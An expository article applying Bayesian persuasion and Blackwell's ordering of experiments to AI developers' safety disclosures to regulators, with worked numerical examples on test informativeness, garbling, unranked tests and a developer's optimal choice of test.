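# Bayesian Persuasion, Blackwell's Ordering and AI Developers' Disclosures to Regulators

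## What developers disclose and how the theory describes it

Information design is the branch of economics that studies how people choose what evidence to produce and reveal, and how those choices affect other people's decisions. In its best-known model, Bayesian persuasion, a sender wants a particular decision, and a receiver decides after seeing evidence the sender arranged. AI developers' disclosures to regulators roughly fit this description. A company wants to release a powerful AI model it has built. The regulator wants the model released only if it is safe, and gets much of its evidence about safety from the company.

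Regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, list the evidence available to them: public leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and media coverage. Developers influence much of this evidence. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, argue that firms often control how risk information is produced and who sees it, and may have incentives to preclude, conceal or distort it. Drawing on the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, they describe firms that steer which research is done, restrict what they share, influence how much outsiders trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging a risk at all. Information design deals mainly with which research is done and what is shared. It is weaker on trust because its standard models assume that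 the receiver interprets evidence correctly.

Developers disclose capability test results, which record how a model did on tasks such as those involving cyberattacks or biological weapons; safety reports, which combine such results with an account of the safeguards; and incident reports, which describe harms and near misses. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that governments receive all of this, together with details of training runs still under way, while rival developers and outside experts receive only the parts about risks and mitigations. California and the EU already require some of this information, as Kodama and Chen (2026) summarise in *Frontier AI safety regulations*.

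Developers may disclose very little when disclosure is voluntary. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that matched the specific model, and nine of those results were out by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases. The companies may have tested those models privately, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company skipped a test or withheld an embarrassing result.

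Legal powers only partly narrow the gap. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers and run its own evaluations. But developers still decide much of what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, as Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists model access, safety evidence before release and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), outside evaluators have done most of their evaluations without access to developers' live internal systems.

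### States, tests and beliefs

In the theory, the developer is the *sender* and the regulator is the *receiver*. The *state* is the fact the regulator wants to know, here whether a model is safe or dangerous to release. The *prior* is the probability the regulator gives to a state before seeing any evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards.

An *experiment*, or test, is a rule that gives the probability of each result in each state. A benchmark, a red-team exercise (in which experts try to make the model misbehave) and a month-long audit all count, provided one can say how often a safe model would pass and how often a dangerous one would. Everything the theory predicts about a test depends on these two rates, but nobody has good estimates of them for most evaluations of advanced AI.

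Bayes' rule turns a prior and a test result into a posterior:

P(safe | pass) = P(safe) × P(pass | safe) ÷ [P(safe) × P(pass | safe) + P(dangerous) × P(pass | dangerous)]

If the regulator's prior probability that a model is safe is 0.6, and a test passes 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, the model passes with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. After a pass, the probability that the model is safe is 0.54 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.82. After a fail, it is 0.06 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.18. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.6, the same as the prior. Because this is true of every test, a developer can choose how the regulator's beliefs spread out but cannot raise their average.

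*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) infers from this that a receiver who updates correctly and then takes the action it judges best cannot expect to do worse with data than without it. This guarantee does not stop the experimenter from choosing whichever informative experiment best suits its own interests. The guarantee fails if the experimenter reports only part of the data and the receiver takes that part at face value, because the receiver's posterior is then wrong.

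### The running example

A model is safe with probability 0.6 and dangerous with probability 0.4. The regulator either approves its release or rejects it. Approving a safe model is worth 1 to the regulator, approving a dangerous one is worth −9, and rejecting either is worth 0. The developer gets 1 from approval and 0 from rejection, whether or not the model is safe.

The numbers are invented, but the yes-or-no decision resembles real proposals. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill that would require government approval before an advanced model is released. They say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

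If the regulator's posterior probability of safety is *p*, approval is worth on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−9) = 10*p* − 9

to it. That is zero at *p* = 0.9 and positive above. The regulator therefore approves at a posterior of 0.9 or more (at exactly 0.9 it is indifferent, and the usual convention has it approve). This cut-off is its *approval threshold*.

With no evidence, the posterior equals the prior of 0.6. Approving would be worth 6 − 9 = −3, so the regulator rejects and gets 0. With perfect evidence, it approves exactly the safe models and gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Any test is therefore worth between 0 and 0.6 to the regulator.

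The test described above is at the bottom of that range. A pass is informative, raising the posterior to 0.82, but the regulator needs 0.9 to approve. It therefore rejects the model after either result and would have done as well without the test. Suppose a stricter version passes the same nine in ten safe models but only one in twenty dangerous ones. A pass then raises the posterior to 0.54 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.96, and the regulator approves. Its expected payoff is 0.54 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.36.

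The developer also prefers the stricter test, because it raises the chance of approval from zero to 0.56. Perfect evidence would raise it to 0.6. Both sides prefer perfect evidence to none, so their interests are not entirely opposed. They conflict over dangerous models, which the developer also wants approved.

Two of the example's simplifications matter for AI. In the example, the developer cares only about approval, whereas a real company would also suffer from an accident. Both sides also start from the same prior, though a developer may well be more confident in its own model than the regulator is.

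### Four situations

What the regulator learns depends on whether it can check the developer's report and whether the developer is bound to a testing plan.

| Situation | Can the regulator check the report? | What test plan binds the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No | None |
| Voluntary disclosure of hard evidence | Yes, if the developer shows the evidence | None |
| Persuasion with commitment | Yes | One that the developer chose |
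| Imposed test | Yes | One that the regulator chose |

*Cheap talk* means statements that nobody can check and that don't themselves change the speaker's payoff. Suppose the developer tells the regulator that its model is safe. If the regulator approved on hearing this, the developer of a dangerous model would say the same thing, so the posterior would stay at 0.6 and approval would be a mistake. The regulator therefore ignores the statement and gets 0. Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests overlap in certain ways, but a developer that wants approval whether its model is safe or dangerous has no reason to change what it says.

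*Hard evidence* is evidence that the developer can withhold but cannot fake, such as test logs the regulator can authenticate. Suppose the developer has proof of whether its model is safe, and the regulator knows it has this proof. If the model is safe, the developer shows the proof. A developer with a dangerous model stays silent, but the regulator treats silence as a sign of danger because a developer with a safe model would have shown its proof. The regulator therefore gets the full 0.6 even if the law doesn't require the developer to disclose anything.

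Economists call this result unravelling. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes the classical setting, in which one party has hard information but cannot commit in advance to what it will disclose, so it discloses whatever gives it the best outcome. In the broader class of games the paper analyses, outcomes range from full revelation to no disclosure. Even in the simple example, unravelling depends heavily on the regulator knowing that the proof exists. The 813 Chinese releases with no safety disclosure fail that condition, because it may be that nobody ran a test.

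In *persuasion with commitment*, the developer picks a test before it knows the result and must then report the result, whatever it is. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) identifies this commitment as a main assumption of the Bayesian persuasion model. The regulator must also know exactly how the developer produces the evidence. A developer would come close to meeting these conditions if it registered an evaluation in advance and an outside laboratory ran it and reported the result straight to the regulator. A developer that runs ten evaluations and writes up only four falls far short of them. Commitment protects the regulator from having results withheld, but it also helps the developer, which can pick a test just strict enough for the regulator to act on a pass.

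With an *imposed test*, the regulator chooses the test. In theory, the developer's strategy then no longer matters, and the regulator only has to decide which test is most useful to it. In the example, it would impose a perfect test and get 0.6. In practice, a perfect test may not exist, or only the developer's own staff may know how to run a good one.

Actual disclosures mix these situations. A single safety report can contain evaluation scores that a regulator could reproduce, selected internal results that the regulator could not have known to ask for, and assurances about company culture that are cheap talk. The rules can be mixed too, as when a regulator requires a minimum test and lets the developer add others.

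### Where the theory came from

The oldest part of the theory concerns experiments without a sender. In papers of 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is more informative than another. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the more informative experiment allows better decisions whatever the decision-maker's objective. The ordering is partial, meaning that for many pairs of experiments, neither ranks above the other. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) counts this among the ordering's limitations.

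Models of senders with their own interests appeared about thirty years later. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the unravelling argument for hard evidence, and in 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow added commitment in "Bayesian Persuasion" (2011). Their leading example is a prosecutor who chooses an investigation to persuade a judge. Economists have since applied the model widely in economics, law and political science.

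As of early December 2026, no published work appears to apply Bayesian persuasion or Blackwell's ordering directly to an AI developer reporting to a regulator. The theorems hold for any product, but AI evaluations may not meet their assumptions, and predictions about AI disclosure are to that extent inferences. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) says there is a lot of room for game theory in AI evaluation and suggests information design as one tool, but it treats the AI system under test as the strategic party. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses persuasion games, but applies them to chatbots and their users.

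*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) has the closest model of an imposed test. In it, developers are more optimistic about harm than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Taxes on expected or realised harm then fail to produce the right amount of testing and release, but a two-stage rule succeeds. The regulator first either permits release or requires a trial on a limited group of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to permit wider release or withdraw the product. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. But the trial produces a public signal that the developer cannot shape or hide, so the disclosure problem does not arise in this model.

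*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to the regulator's ignorance. Its regulator sees only a model's outward behaviour on a finite sample and offers a menu of licences, each of which ties the price a company may charge to the evidence observed. The regulator designs the menu so that companies with non-compliant models expect to lose their entry fee and stay out of the market. The paper proves that a menu can keep out every non-compliant company and attract every compliant one only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. Roughly, a company must not be able to pass by switching at random between two models that would each fail. Checklists that fail a model over a single item typically violate this condition. The company chooses whether to enter the market but does not choose the test.

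Some work on AI does study selective disclosure, with rival laboratories as the audience. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two laboratories that can share evidence of danger with each other, and finds that disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in the shared evidence. In Ding's (2026) *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a laboratory has verifiable evidence that its model is dangerous and decides whether to publish it. Publication lets defenders patch the systems at risk, but it also hints to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead. The most advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because they have the most to lose if a competitor speeds up.

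Ding's analysis of rewards for reporting is relevant to disclosure rules more generally. In a range of cases, a larger reward leads to more warnings but also makes the competitor more likely to speed up after each one, while the competitor's belief about how advanced the reporting laboratory is stays the same. Someone who judged the scheme by the number and technical content of the published warnings would see the improvement but miss the competitor's greater tendency to speed up.

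## Comparing two disclosures with Blackwell's ordering

Someone drafting a disclosure rule has to choose what evidence to require. The choice might be between a full evaluation report and a summary of it, or between a test that passes some dangerous models and one that fails some safe models. The drafter can use Blackwell's theorem to determine whether one option is better for every regulator, whatever its priorities, or whether the better option depends on how bad each mistake is.

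### The theorem

We can write a test as a table with one row for each state and one column for each result. Each entry is the probability of that result in that state, so every row adds up to 1. Here are the two tests from the running example, the stricter S and the more lenient L.

| State | S: pass | S: fail | L: pass | L: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Dangerous | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

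A *garbling* changes a test's results by a rule that depends only on the result and never looks at the state again. The rule is also a table, M, whose entries give the probability of turning each original result into each new one. Test Q is a garbling of test P if some M, with non-negative entries and rows that add up to 1, satisfies

Q = PM

The chance of a new result in a given state is the chance of each original result in that state times the chance that M turns it into the new one, added up over all the original results.

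L is a garbling of S. Suppose a clerk who doesn't know which models are safe runs S, then reports a pass for about 97% of the models that pass S and 26% of those that fail. Safe models are reported as passing with probability 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.26, or about 0.9. Dangerous ones are reported as passing with probability 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.26, or about 0.3. These are L's pass rates.

The theorem, which goes back to Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, is that the following statements are equivalent:

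- Q is a garbling of P.
- Every decision-maker, whatever its prior, options and payoffs, expects to do at least as well with P as with Q.
- P's posteriors are a *mean-preserving spread* of Q's. That is, one can get P's posteriors by splitting each of Q's into several that average back to it.

When they hold, P is *more informative* than Q, or strictly "at least as informative", since two tests can be garblings of each other. The second statement covers all priors, but according to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, it is enough to check every decision at a single prior that gives each state positive probability. A developer and a regulator who disagree about how likely a model is to be safe will therefore still agree on which tests are more informative.

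### Why the statements are equivalent

Suppose Q is a garbling of P, and a regulator has a good plan for acting on Q's results. If it gets P's results instead, it can apply the garbling itself with a random number generator and then follow the same plan. Its expected payoff is the same, so P cannot be worse for the regulator.

The proof of the converse uses geometry. Each plan based on P gives a probability for each action in each state, and these probabilities are the coordinates of a point. The points for all such plans form a convex set, because a regulator can reach any point between two plans by randomising between them. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* compares experiments through similar sets, with expected losses as the coordinates.

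Now suppose the only available actions are to announce one of Q's possible results. Someone who has Q can reproduce Q's table by announcing the result they get, but someone who has P can reproduce it only if Q is a garbling of P. If Q is not a garbling of P, its table is a point outside the set of tables achievable with P, and some flat surface separates the point from the set. The coefficients of that surface give a payoff for each action in each state, and these payoffs define a decision in which someone with Q does better than anyone with P.

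The statement about posteriors holds because a garbled result pools several original results, so its posterior is a weighted average of theirs. S produces posteriors of 0.96 and 0.14, and L's posteriors of 0.82 and 0.18 lie between them. The regulator's best payoff, as a function of its posterior, is the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. In the running example it is zero up to 0.9 and 10*p* − 9 after that. This function is convex, so spreading the posteriors out around the same mean can raise its average but never lower it.

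### Checking a pair of tests

The most general check is to look for the garbling table M. The conditions on M are all linear, so standard linear-programming software will either find a suitable table or establish that none exists. If none exists, the software can find payoffs for which the regulator does better with Q than with P, which may show the person drafting the rule what kind of regulator would object.

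With two states, one can do the check by hand by computing the average of max(*p* − *t*, 0), where *p* is the posterior probability of safety and *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. P is more informative than Q exactly when P's average is at least as large as Q's at every *t*. The check works because any convex function of a single variable can be built from a straight line and functions of this form. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) use an equivalent condition in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*. If the tests have finitely many results, one only needs to check the values of *t* that equal posteriors P can produce, because between adjacent ones P's average is a straight line in *t* while Q's is convex.

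If a correct approval is worth 1 and the regulator's approval threshold is *t*, the regulator's expected payoff is the average divided by 1 − *t*.

When P has only two results, the check is shorter, because P is more informative than Q exactly when all of Q's posteriors lie between P's two. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) proves a version for more states. It applies when P has as many results as there are states and the likelihood ratios of those results form the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three states, a tetrahedron for four). P is then more informative than Q exactly when the likelihood ratios of all of Q's results fall inside the simplex.

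Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, notes that with two states the comparison depends on the two kinds of error, here passing a dangerous model and failing a safe one. *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures* (2018) expresses the criterion graphically, using the region of all combinations of pass rates for safe and dangerous models that someone could achieve by acting on a test's results. P is more informative if and only if its region contains Q's. The upper edge of the region is closely related to the ROC curve that engineers use to judge classifiers, and *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) develops a statistical test of whether one such curve lies above another. Using this statistical test on safety evaluations would require results from many models already known to be safe or dangerous, and for catastrophic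 risks evaluators have very few known dangerous models.

The simplest ordered pair is two tests that always pass safe models and pass dangerous ones at rates *x* and *y*, with *x* below *y*. Start with the first test and turn each fail into a pass with probability (*y* − *x*)/(1 − *x*). Safe models never fail, so nothing changes for them. Dangerous models now pass at a rate of

*x* + (1 − *x*) × (*y* − *x*)/(1 − *x*) = *y*

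which is the second test. The first is therefore more informative.

If *x* is 5% and *y* is 10%, the conversion turns about 5.3% of fails into passes. In the running example, a regulator that approves after a pass gets 0.6 minus 3.6 times the share of dangerous models that pass, which is 0.42 for the first test and 0.24 for the second. Once that share exceeds one in six, a pass no longer raises the posterior to 0.9, and the test has no value to this regulator. A test that passes 20% of dangerous models is more informative than one that passes 50%, so it is never worse for any regulator, but this regulator would get 0 from either.

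### Two tests that the ordering cannot rank

Test A passes all safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. Test B passes 80% of safe models and no dangerous ones. So a model that fails A must be dangerous, and a model that passes B must be safe.

With the prior of 0.6, A produces a posterior of about 0.88 after a pass and 0 after a fail, while B produces 1 after a pass and about 0.23 after a fail. Neither pair of posteriors lies within the range of the other, so neither test is more informative than the other. Equivalently, neither test can be reproduced by garbling the other's results. Safe models always pass A and pass B 80% of the time, so reproducing B from A's results would require keeping 80% of the passes. But then 16% of dangerous models would pass, and none pass B. Reproducing A from B's results would require turning every fail into a pass, because safe models sometimes fail B. Every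 dangerous model would then pass, although some fail A.

The table gives the average of max(*p* − *t*, 0) for both tests, and the resulting payoff to a regulator with threshold *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong approval | Average, A | Average, B | Payoff, A | Payoff, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.056 | 0.096 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
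| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.48 |

At the running example's threshold of 0.9, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.48. If a wrong approval costs only 1, the threshold falls to 0.5 and A comes out ahead, 0.52 to 0.48. (That regulator would approve even with no evidence, for a payoff of 0.2, so what it gains from the tests is 0.32 and 0.28.)

The averages cross at 0.6, which is the prior. For A and B they cross at the prior whatever its value, because the two tests make different kinds of mistakes at the same rate. A regulator that would have released the model without any evidence does better with A, and one that would have blocked it does better with B. So two agencies with the same beliefs can disagree about which test to require even when both understand the statistics.

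No single score for informativeness can reproduce Blackwell's ordering, because a score compares every pair of tests and the ordering leaves many pairs unranked. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* warns against using one such score, the variance of the posteriors. The variance is about 0.169 for A and 0.148 for B, so a regulator with a threshold of 0.9 that chose its test by variance would pick A, which is worthless to it. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2024) works out which scores never contradict Blackwell's ordering, by checking whether a score falls when one replaces a small share of one result with another at the same rate in every state. Variance passes this check. But any score that passes must still rank A and B or call them equal, and some regulator will have good reason to disagree.

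The regulator could also ask for the results of both tests. Suppose their errors are independent given whether the model is safe or dangerous. A model that passes B is safe, one that fails A is dangerous, and one that passes A but fails B leaves the posterior at the prior of 0.6. The combination is more informative than either test alone. Yet a regulator that can only approve or reject gets the same payoff from it as from the better single test for its threshold, which is 0.48 at a threshold of 0.9 and 0.52 at a threshold of 0.5. The combination can be worth more if the regulator has other options, such as allowing release to a limited group of users.

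### Summaries, redactions and extra results

Many comparisons that matter for disclosure rules can be made without knowing the underlying tests' error rates, such as how often a dangerous model would pass. A summary is a garbling of the report it summarises, because its author works from the report. So is a pass-or-fail verdict based on a numerical score, or a report with pages removed by a fixed rule. In each case the full version is more informative. Liu makes the same point about monitoring logs, noting that someone can deliberately degrade a rich log, but a poorer log may not support every policy that the rich log does.

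Missing detail can matter a lot for AI benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five safety benchmarks by crossing their prompt sets with their scoring methods. The choice of scoring method changed the models' estimated safety more than the choice of prompts did, and models in the middle of the ranking changed places. A score reported without its scoring method is a garbling of the same score reported with it, so a reader who doesn't know the method has to average over the ones the developer might have used.

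A redacted report is guaranteed to be a garbling of the full report only if whoever redacts it uses no knowledge from outside the report. Suppose safe and dangerous models are equally likely to get any given score on a benchmark. The developer knows from other work whether its model is dangerous, and blacks out the score only when it is. The redacted report then reveals whether the model is dangerous, even though the full report reveals nothing about it. The redacted report isn't a garbling of the full one, because the redaction depended directly on whether the model was dangerous. Few developers would choose that rule, but the example shows why a regulator may learn something from what a company decides to remove.

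Adding a result never makes a disclosure less informative, because the recipient can ignore the extra result. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* compares one run of a test with two independent runs, where each run is right with probability 3/4 in either state. Two runs are more informative, because ignoring the second result leaves the same information as one run.

The value of the second run depends on the decision. It has no value to someone who thinks the two states are equally likely and wants only to guess the right one. If the runs disagree, the posterior returns to one half, so neither guess is better, and if they agree, the guess is the same as after the first run. The second run matters more in the running example. One pass raises the posterior from 0.6 to 0.82, which is too low for approval. Two passes raise it to 0.93, which is high enough, so adding the second run raises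 the regulator's payoff from 0 to about 0.11.

All this assumes that reading a disclosure takes no time or effort. A regulator with a small staff may do worse with ten thousand pages than with ten, and Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover that. The theorem also treats the tests as fixed, although a rule that demands more disclosure may change which tests a developer chooses to run.

A regulator that has the more informative of two tests, P, may still want the other, Q. The theorem compares each test taken alone, and knowing that Q is a garbling of P does not determine how their results are jointly distributed. Q's result is useless to a regulator that has already seen P's if someone produced it by adding noise to P's, but it adds information if Q is a separate, noisier measurement. An independent laboratory's crude replication can therefore be worth having alongside a developer's better test.

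### Tests of different risks

Suppose one perfectly accurate evaluation establishes whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and another establishes whether it can break into computer networks. The biological result is the same whether or not the model is good at hacking, so no garbling of it can reproduce the hacking result, and the reverse is also true. Blackwell's ordering therefore ranks neither evaluation above the other, despite their accuracy, because each leaves out a fact that some decisions depend on.

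Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, gives an example with the same structure, in which there are three states and one source reveals whether the first holds while another reveals whether the third does. Wang studies the value of choosing a source after learning what the decision is. In AI regulation, this would correspond to a standing power to call for either evaluation, rather than a fixed requirement for one. The paper proves that a choice between two sources is at least as good as a given third source in every decision exactly when some lottery over the two, with fixed odds and the chosen source revealed, is more informative than the third. Someone designing such a power can therefore use Blackwell's ordering to compare it with a third evaluation, without checking every decision separately.

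The same evaluation can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that safety evaluations are informative and that the useful question is which propositions they establish. It suggests that existing public benchmarks could be adequate for harms that occur often. A few hundred clean runs are good evidence against a failure that happens once in twenty attempts, but weak evidence against one that happens once in a million. A disclosure rule that requires "safety testing" without naming the risk leaves the state undefined, so Blackwell's ordering cannot be used to compare disclosures made under it.

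### Weaker orderings

We can rank more pairs only if we stop requiring every decision-maker to agree. An obvious way is to consider only decisions with two options, since the regulator in the running example can only approve or reject. This adds no rankings when there are two states, though it sometimes does when there are more. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) includes the result that if Q has only two outcomes, any test that does at least as well as Q in every two-option decision is already more informative in Blackwell's full sense, so the restriction adds no rankings above a pass-or-fail test.

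**Lehmann's order.** The statistician Erich Lehmann proposed a different restriction in 1988. His order applies when states run from low to high, higher results indicate higher states, and higher actions work better in higher states. Deciding how widely to release a model fits this pattern if models can be ranked on a single scale of safety. Cheng and Kim explain that a Blackwell garbling must add the same noise in every state, while Lehmann's order also allows noise that varies by state if it makes high results more likely in low states.

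Suppose a model can be safe, borderline or dangerous. Test C passes 90% of safe models, 50% of borderline ones and 10% of dangerous ones. Test D is the same except that it passes 30% of dangerous models. Blackwell's ordering does not rank C above D, even though C seems clearly better at separating safe models from dangerous ones. For example, a researcher might be choosing models to study from a pool with equal numbers of each kind. To this researcher, a safe or dangerous model is worth 1 and a borderline one is worth −2. The average value of picking a model is zero after either result of C but positive after a pass on D, so D is the better test for this purpose.

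No regulator deciding on release has payoffs like these, in which dangerous models are worth as much as safe ones. Lehmann's order excludes such decisions and ranks C above D. Test D is the same as C except that two-ninths of the dangerous models that fail C pass instead. Lehmann's order cannot rank A and B, because with two states it is the same as Blackwell's. It also cannot compare a biological test with a cyber test, because the states no longer lie on one scale. It is less convenient than Blackwell's order for menus of tests. Wang shows that being able to choose between two sources can be better than having a third in every decision Lehmann's order covers, even though no fixed lottery over the two is.

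Blackwell's ordering is useful because it can be read in terms of either value or noise. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) identifies which orderings can be read both ways. They are the ones generated by a family of payoff functions that includes the pointwise maximum of any two of its members. Roughly, if the family includes two decisions, it must also include a decision that offers the options of both.

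Two tests that are unranked when run once may become ranked when run many times. Mu and colleagues discuss an example due to Yaron Azrieli. One test reveals the state half the time and otherwise shows nothing. The other always gives an answer and is right 90% of the time. Suppose each test is run only once. Someone who thinks the states are equally likely and wants to guess the right one prefers the second test, because it gives a 90% chance of being right and the first gives 75%. Someone who needs to be 95% sure before acting prefers the first.

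With enough independent runs, the first test is more informative. The chance that it has still shown nothing halves with every run, while the chance of a wrong verdict from the second falls only to about 0.6 of its previous value. Mu and colleagues prove that, with two states and leaving aside some borderline cases, one test becomes more informative than another after enough runs exactly when it has the higher Rényi divergences, which measure how far apart the distributions of results are in the two states. They also show that, under the same condition, there is some independent source of evidence that can be added to both tests so that the combination containing the test with the higher divergences is more informative. Whether two disclosures can be ranked therefore depends partly on what else the regulator will see.

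Repeating A and B the same number of times never makes one more informative than the other. Swapping "safe" with "dangerous" and "pass" with "fail" turns A into B and B into A. So if many runs of A were more informative than the same number of runs of B, the reverse would also be true, and the two would be equivalent. They aren't, because only B can prove that a model is safe.

With more than two states, Mu and colleagues found conditions that any such ranking must satisfy and conjectured that they were also sufficient. Liu disproves the conjecture with a pair of two-result tests on three states that meets all the conditions but stays unranked however many times one runs the tests. For AI, a more basic worry is whether repeated runs are independent. Running the same benchmark on the same model a thousand times mostly repeats the benchmark's blind spots, so runs after the first may add much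 less than the theory assumes.

*Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a decision-maker that has no prior but sees the whole distribution of a test's results across a population. The decision-maker judges each action by the worst case consistent with that distribution. One test is more informative than another in this sense if multiplying its table by some matrix gives the other's table. This is a weaker requirement than garbling because the matrix may contain negative numbers.

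By this standard A and B are equally good. If A passes 68% of a large number of models, the share that is safe must be 60%, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If B passes 48% of them, the share is again 60%. A regulator setting policy for a whole class of models could therefore use either test. But neither pass rate shows which models are safe, so this equivalence doesn't help a regulator decide on a single release.

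When two tests are unranked, there is still a limit to how much a regulator could lose by having the wrong one. Wang shows that, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the largest possible loss is the *Le Cam deficiency*, which is the smallest error, in the worst state, with which a garbling of one test can imitate the other. For A and B it is 2/15, or about 0.13, in both directions. The regulator's own payoffs run from −9 to 1, so on that scale the loss is at most 1.33, more than twice what perfect evidence is worth in the example. When one kind of mistake is very harmful, it is better to compute the payoffs directly.

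*Weighted Garbling* (2024) studies an order that lets one change how often each of a test's results occurs before garbling the test. With two states, this means comparing how extreme the posteriors can get. A's posteriors run from 0 to 0.88 and B's from 0.23 to 1, so A and B remain unranked because neither range contains the other. An inspection that reveals the state one time in a hundred, and otherwise shows nothing, ranks above both. The order helps determine whether a disclosure could ever justify approval, but it is a poor guide to how useful the disclosure usually is.

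A regulator may also want data to reward honest reporting. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug company that could falsify its trials and an agency that can afford to test the drug on only one random patient. One patient is far too few to estimate how often the drug works. But if the company reports a success rate of *m* and receives 1 − (*m* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the patient responds and 0 if not, it maximises its expected payment by reporting its true estimate.

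With data from two patients, the agency can also get the company to report its uncertainty honestly as a variance, but no finite number of patients is enough to get an honest report of the median. Data that are more informative in Blackwell's sense are always at least as good for getting honest reports. Less informative data can sometimes be just as good, because some noise makes data worse for learning without changing the incentive to report honestly. A small set of trusted tests could therefore help an AI regulator even if the results were too noisy to decide whether a model should be released, as long as the regulator could attach payments or penalties to the developer's report.

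## Predicting which test a developer will choose

Blackwell's ordering ranks individual tests, but a disclosure regime usually permits a set of tests from which the developer chooses. Judging the regime therefore requires predicting that choice, because permitting better tests does not guarantee better information.

Suppose the regulator in the running example accepts only the stricter test, S. As before, the developer wins approval with probability 0.56, and the regulator's payoff is 0.36. The regulator then relaxes the rule and accepts any test, including a perfect one. The developer switches to a test that passes every safe model and one dangerous model in six. Its chance of approval rises to two-thirds, and the regulator's payoff drops to 0.

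### Finding the developer's best test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the method for finding this test. In its model, the sender can choose any test at no cost. In its courtroom example, the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and convicts if that probability rises to 0.5 or more. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

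Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a spread of posteriors can come from a test if and only if it averages to the prior. So one can search through these spreads instead of tests. With two states, the search takes five steps.

1. Plot the developer's payoff against the regulator's posterior, assuming that the regulator acts in its own interest. In the running example the payoff is 0 below a posterior of 0.9 and 1 from there on.
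2. Draw the smallest concave function that is nowhere below this graph. It looks like a string stretched tight over the top. Here it climbs in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.9, and then stays flat.
3. Read off its height at the prior. At 0.6 the height is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two-thirds, which is the highest chance of approval that any test can give the developer.
4. Find where the straight piece above the prior touches the graph. It does so at 0 and 0.9, and these are the posteriors that the best test produces. They average to 0.6 only if 0.9 occurs two-thirds of the time.
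5. Convert the posteriors into pass rates, using P(pass | state) = P(state | pass) × P(pass) ÷ P(state). For safe models this gives 0.9 × 2/3 ÷ 0.6 = 1, and for dangerous ones 0.1 × 2/3 ÷ 0.4 = 1/6.

A test with two results gives the developer an average payoff that lies on the straight line between two points of the graph, at the prior. The string works because it follows the highest of these lines.

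Out of 300 models, 180 are safe and 120 are dangerous. All the safe models and 20 of the dangerous ones pass the resulting test, K. The regulator approves these 200 models, a tenth of which are dangerous. It gains 180 from the safe ones and loses 9 × 20 = 180 from the dangerous ones, so it does no better than if it had rejected every model.

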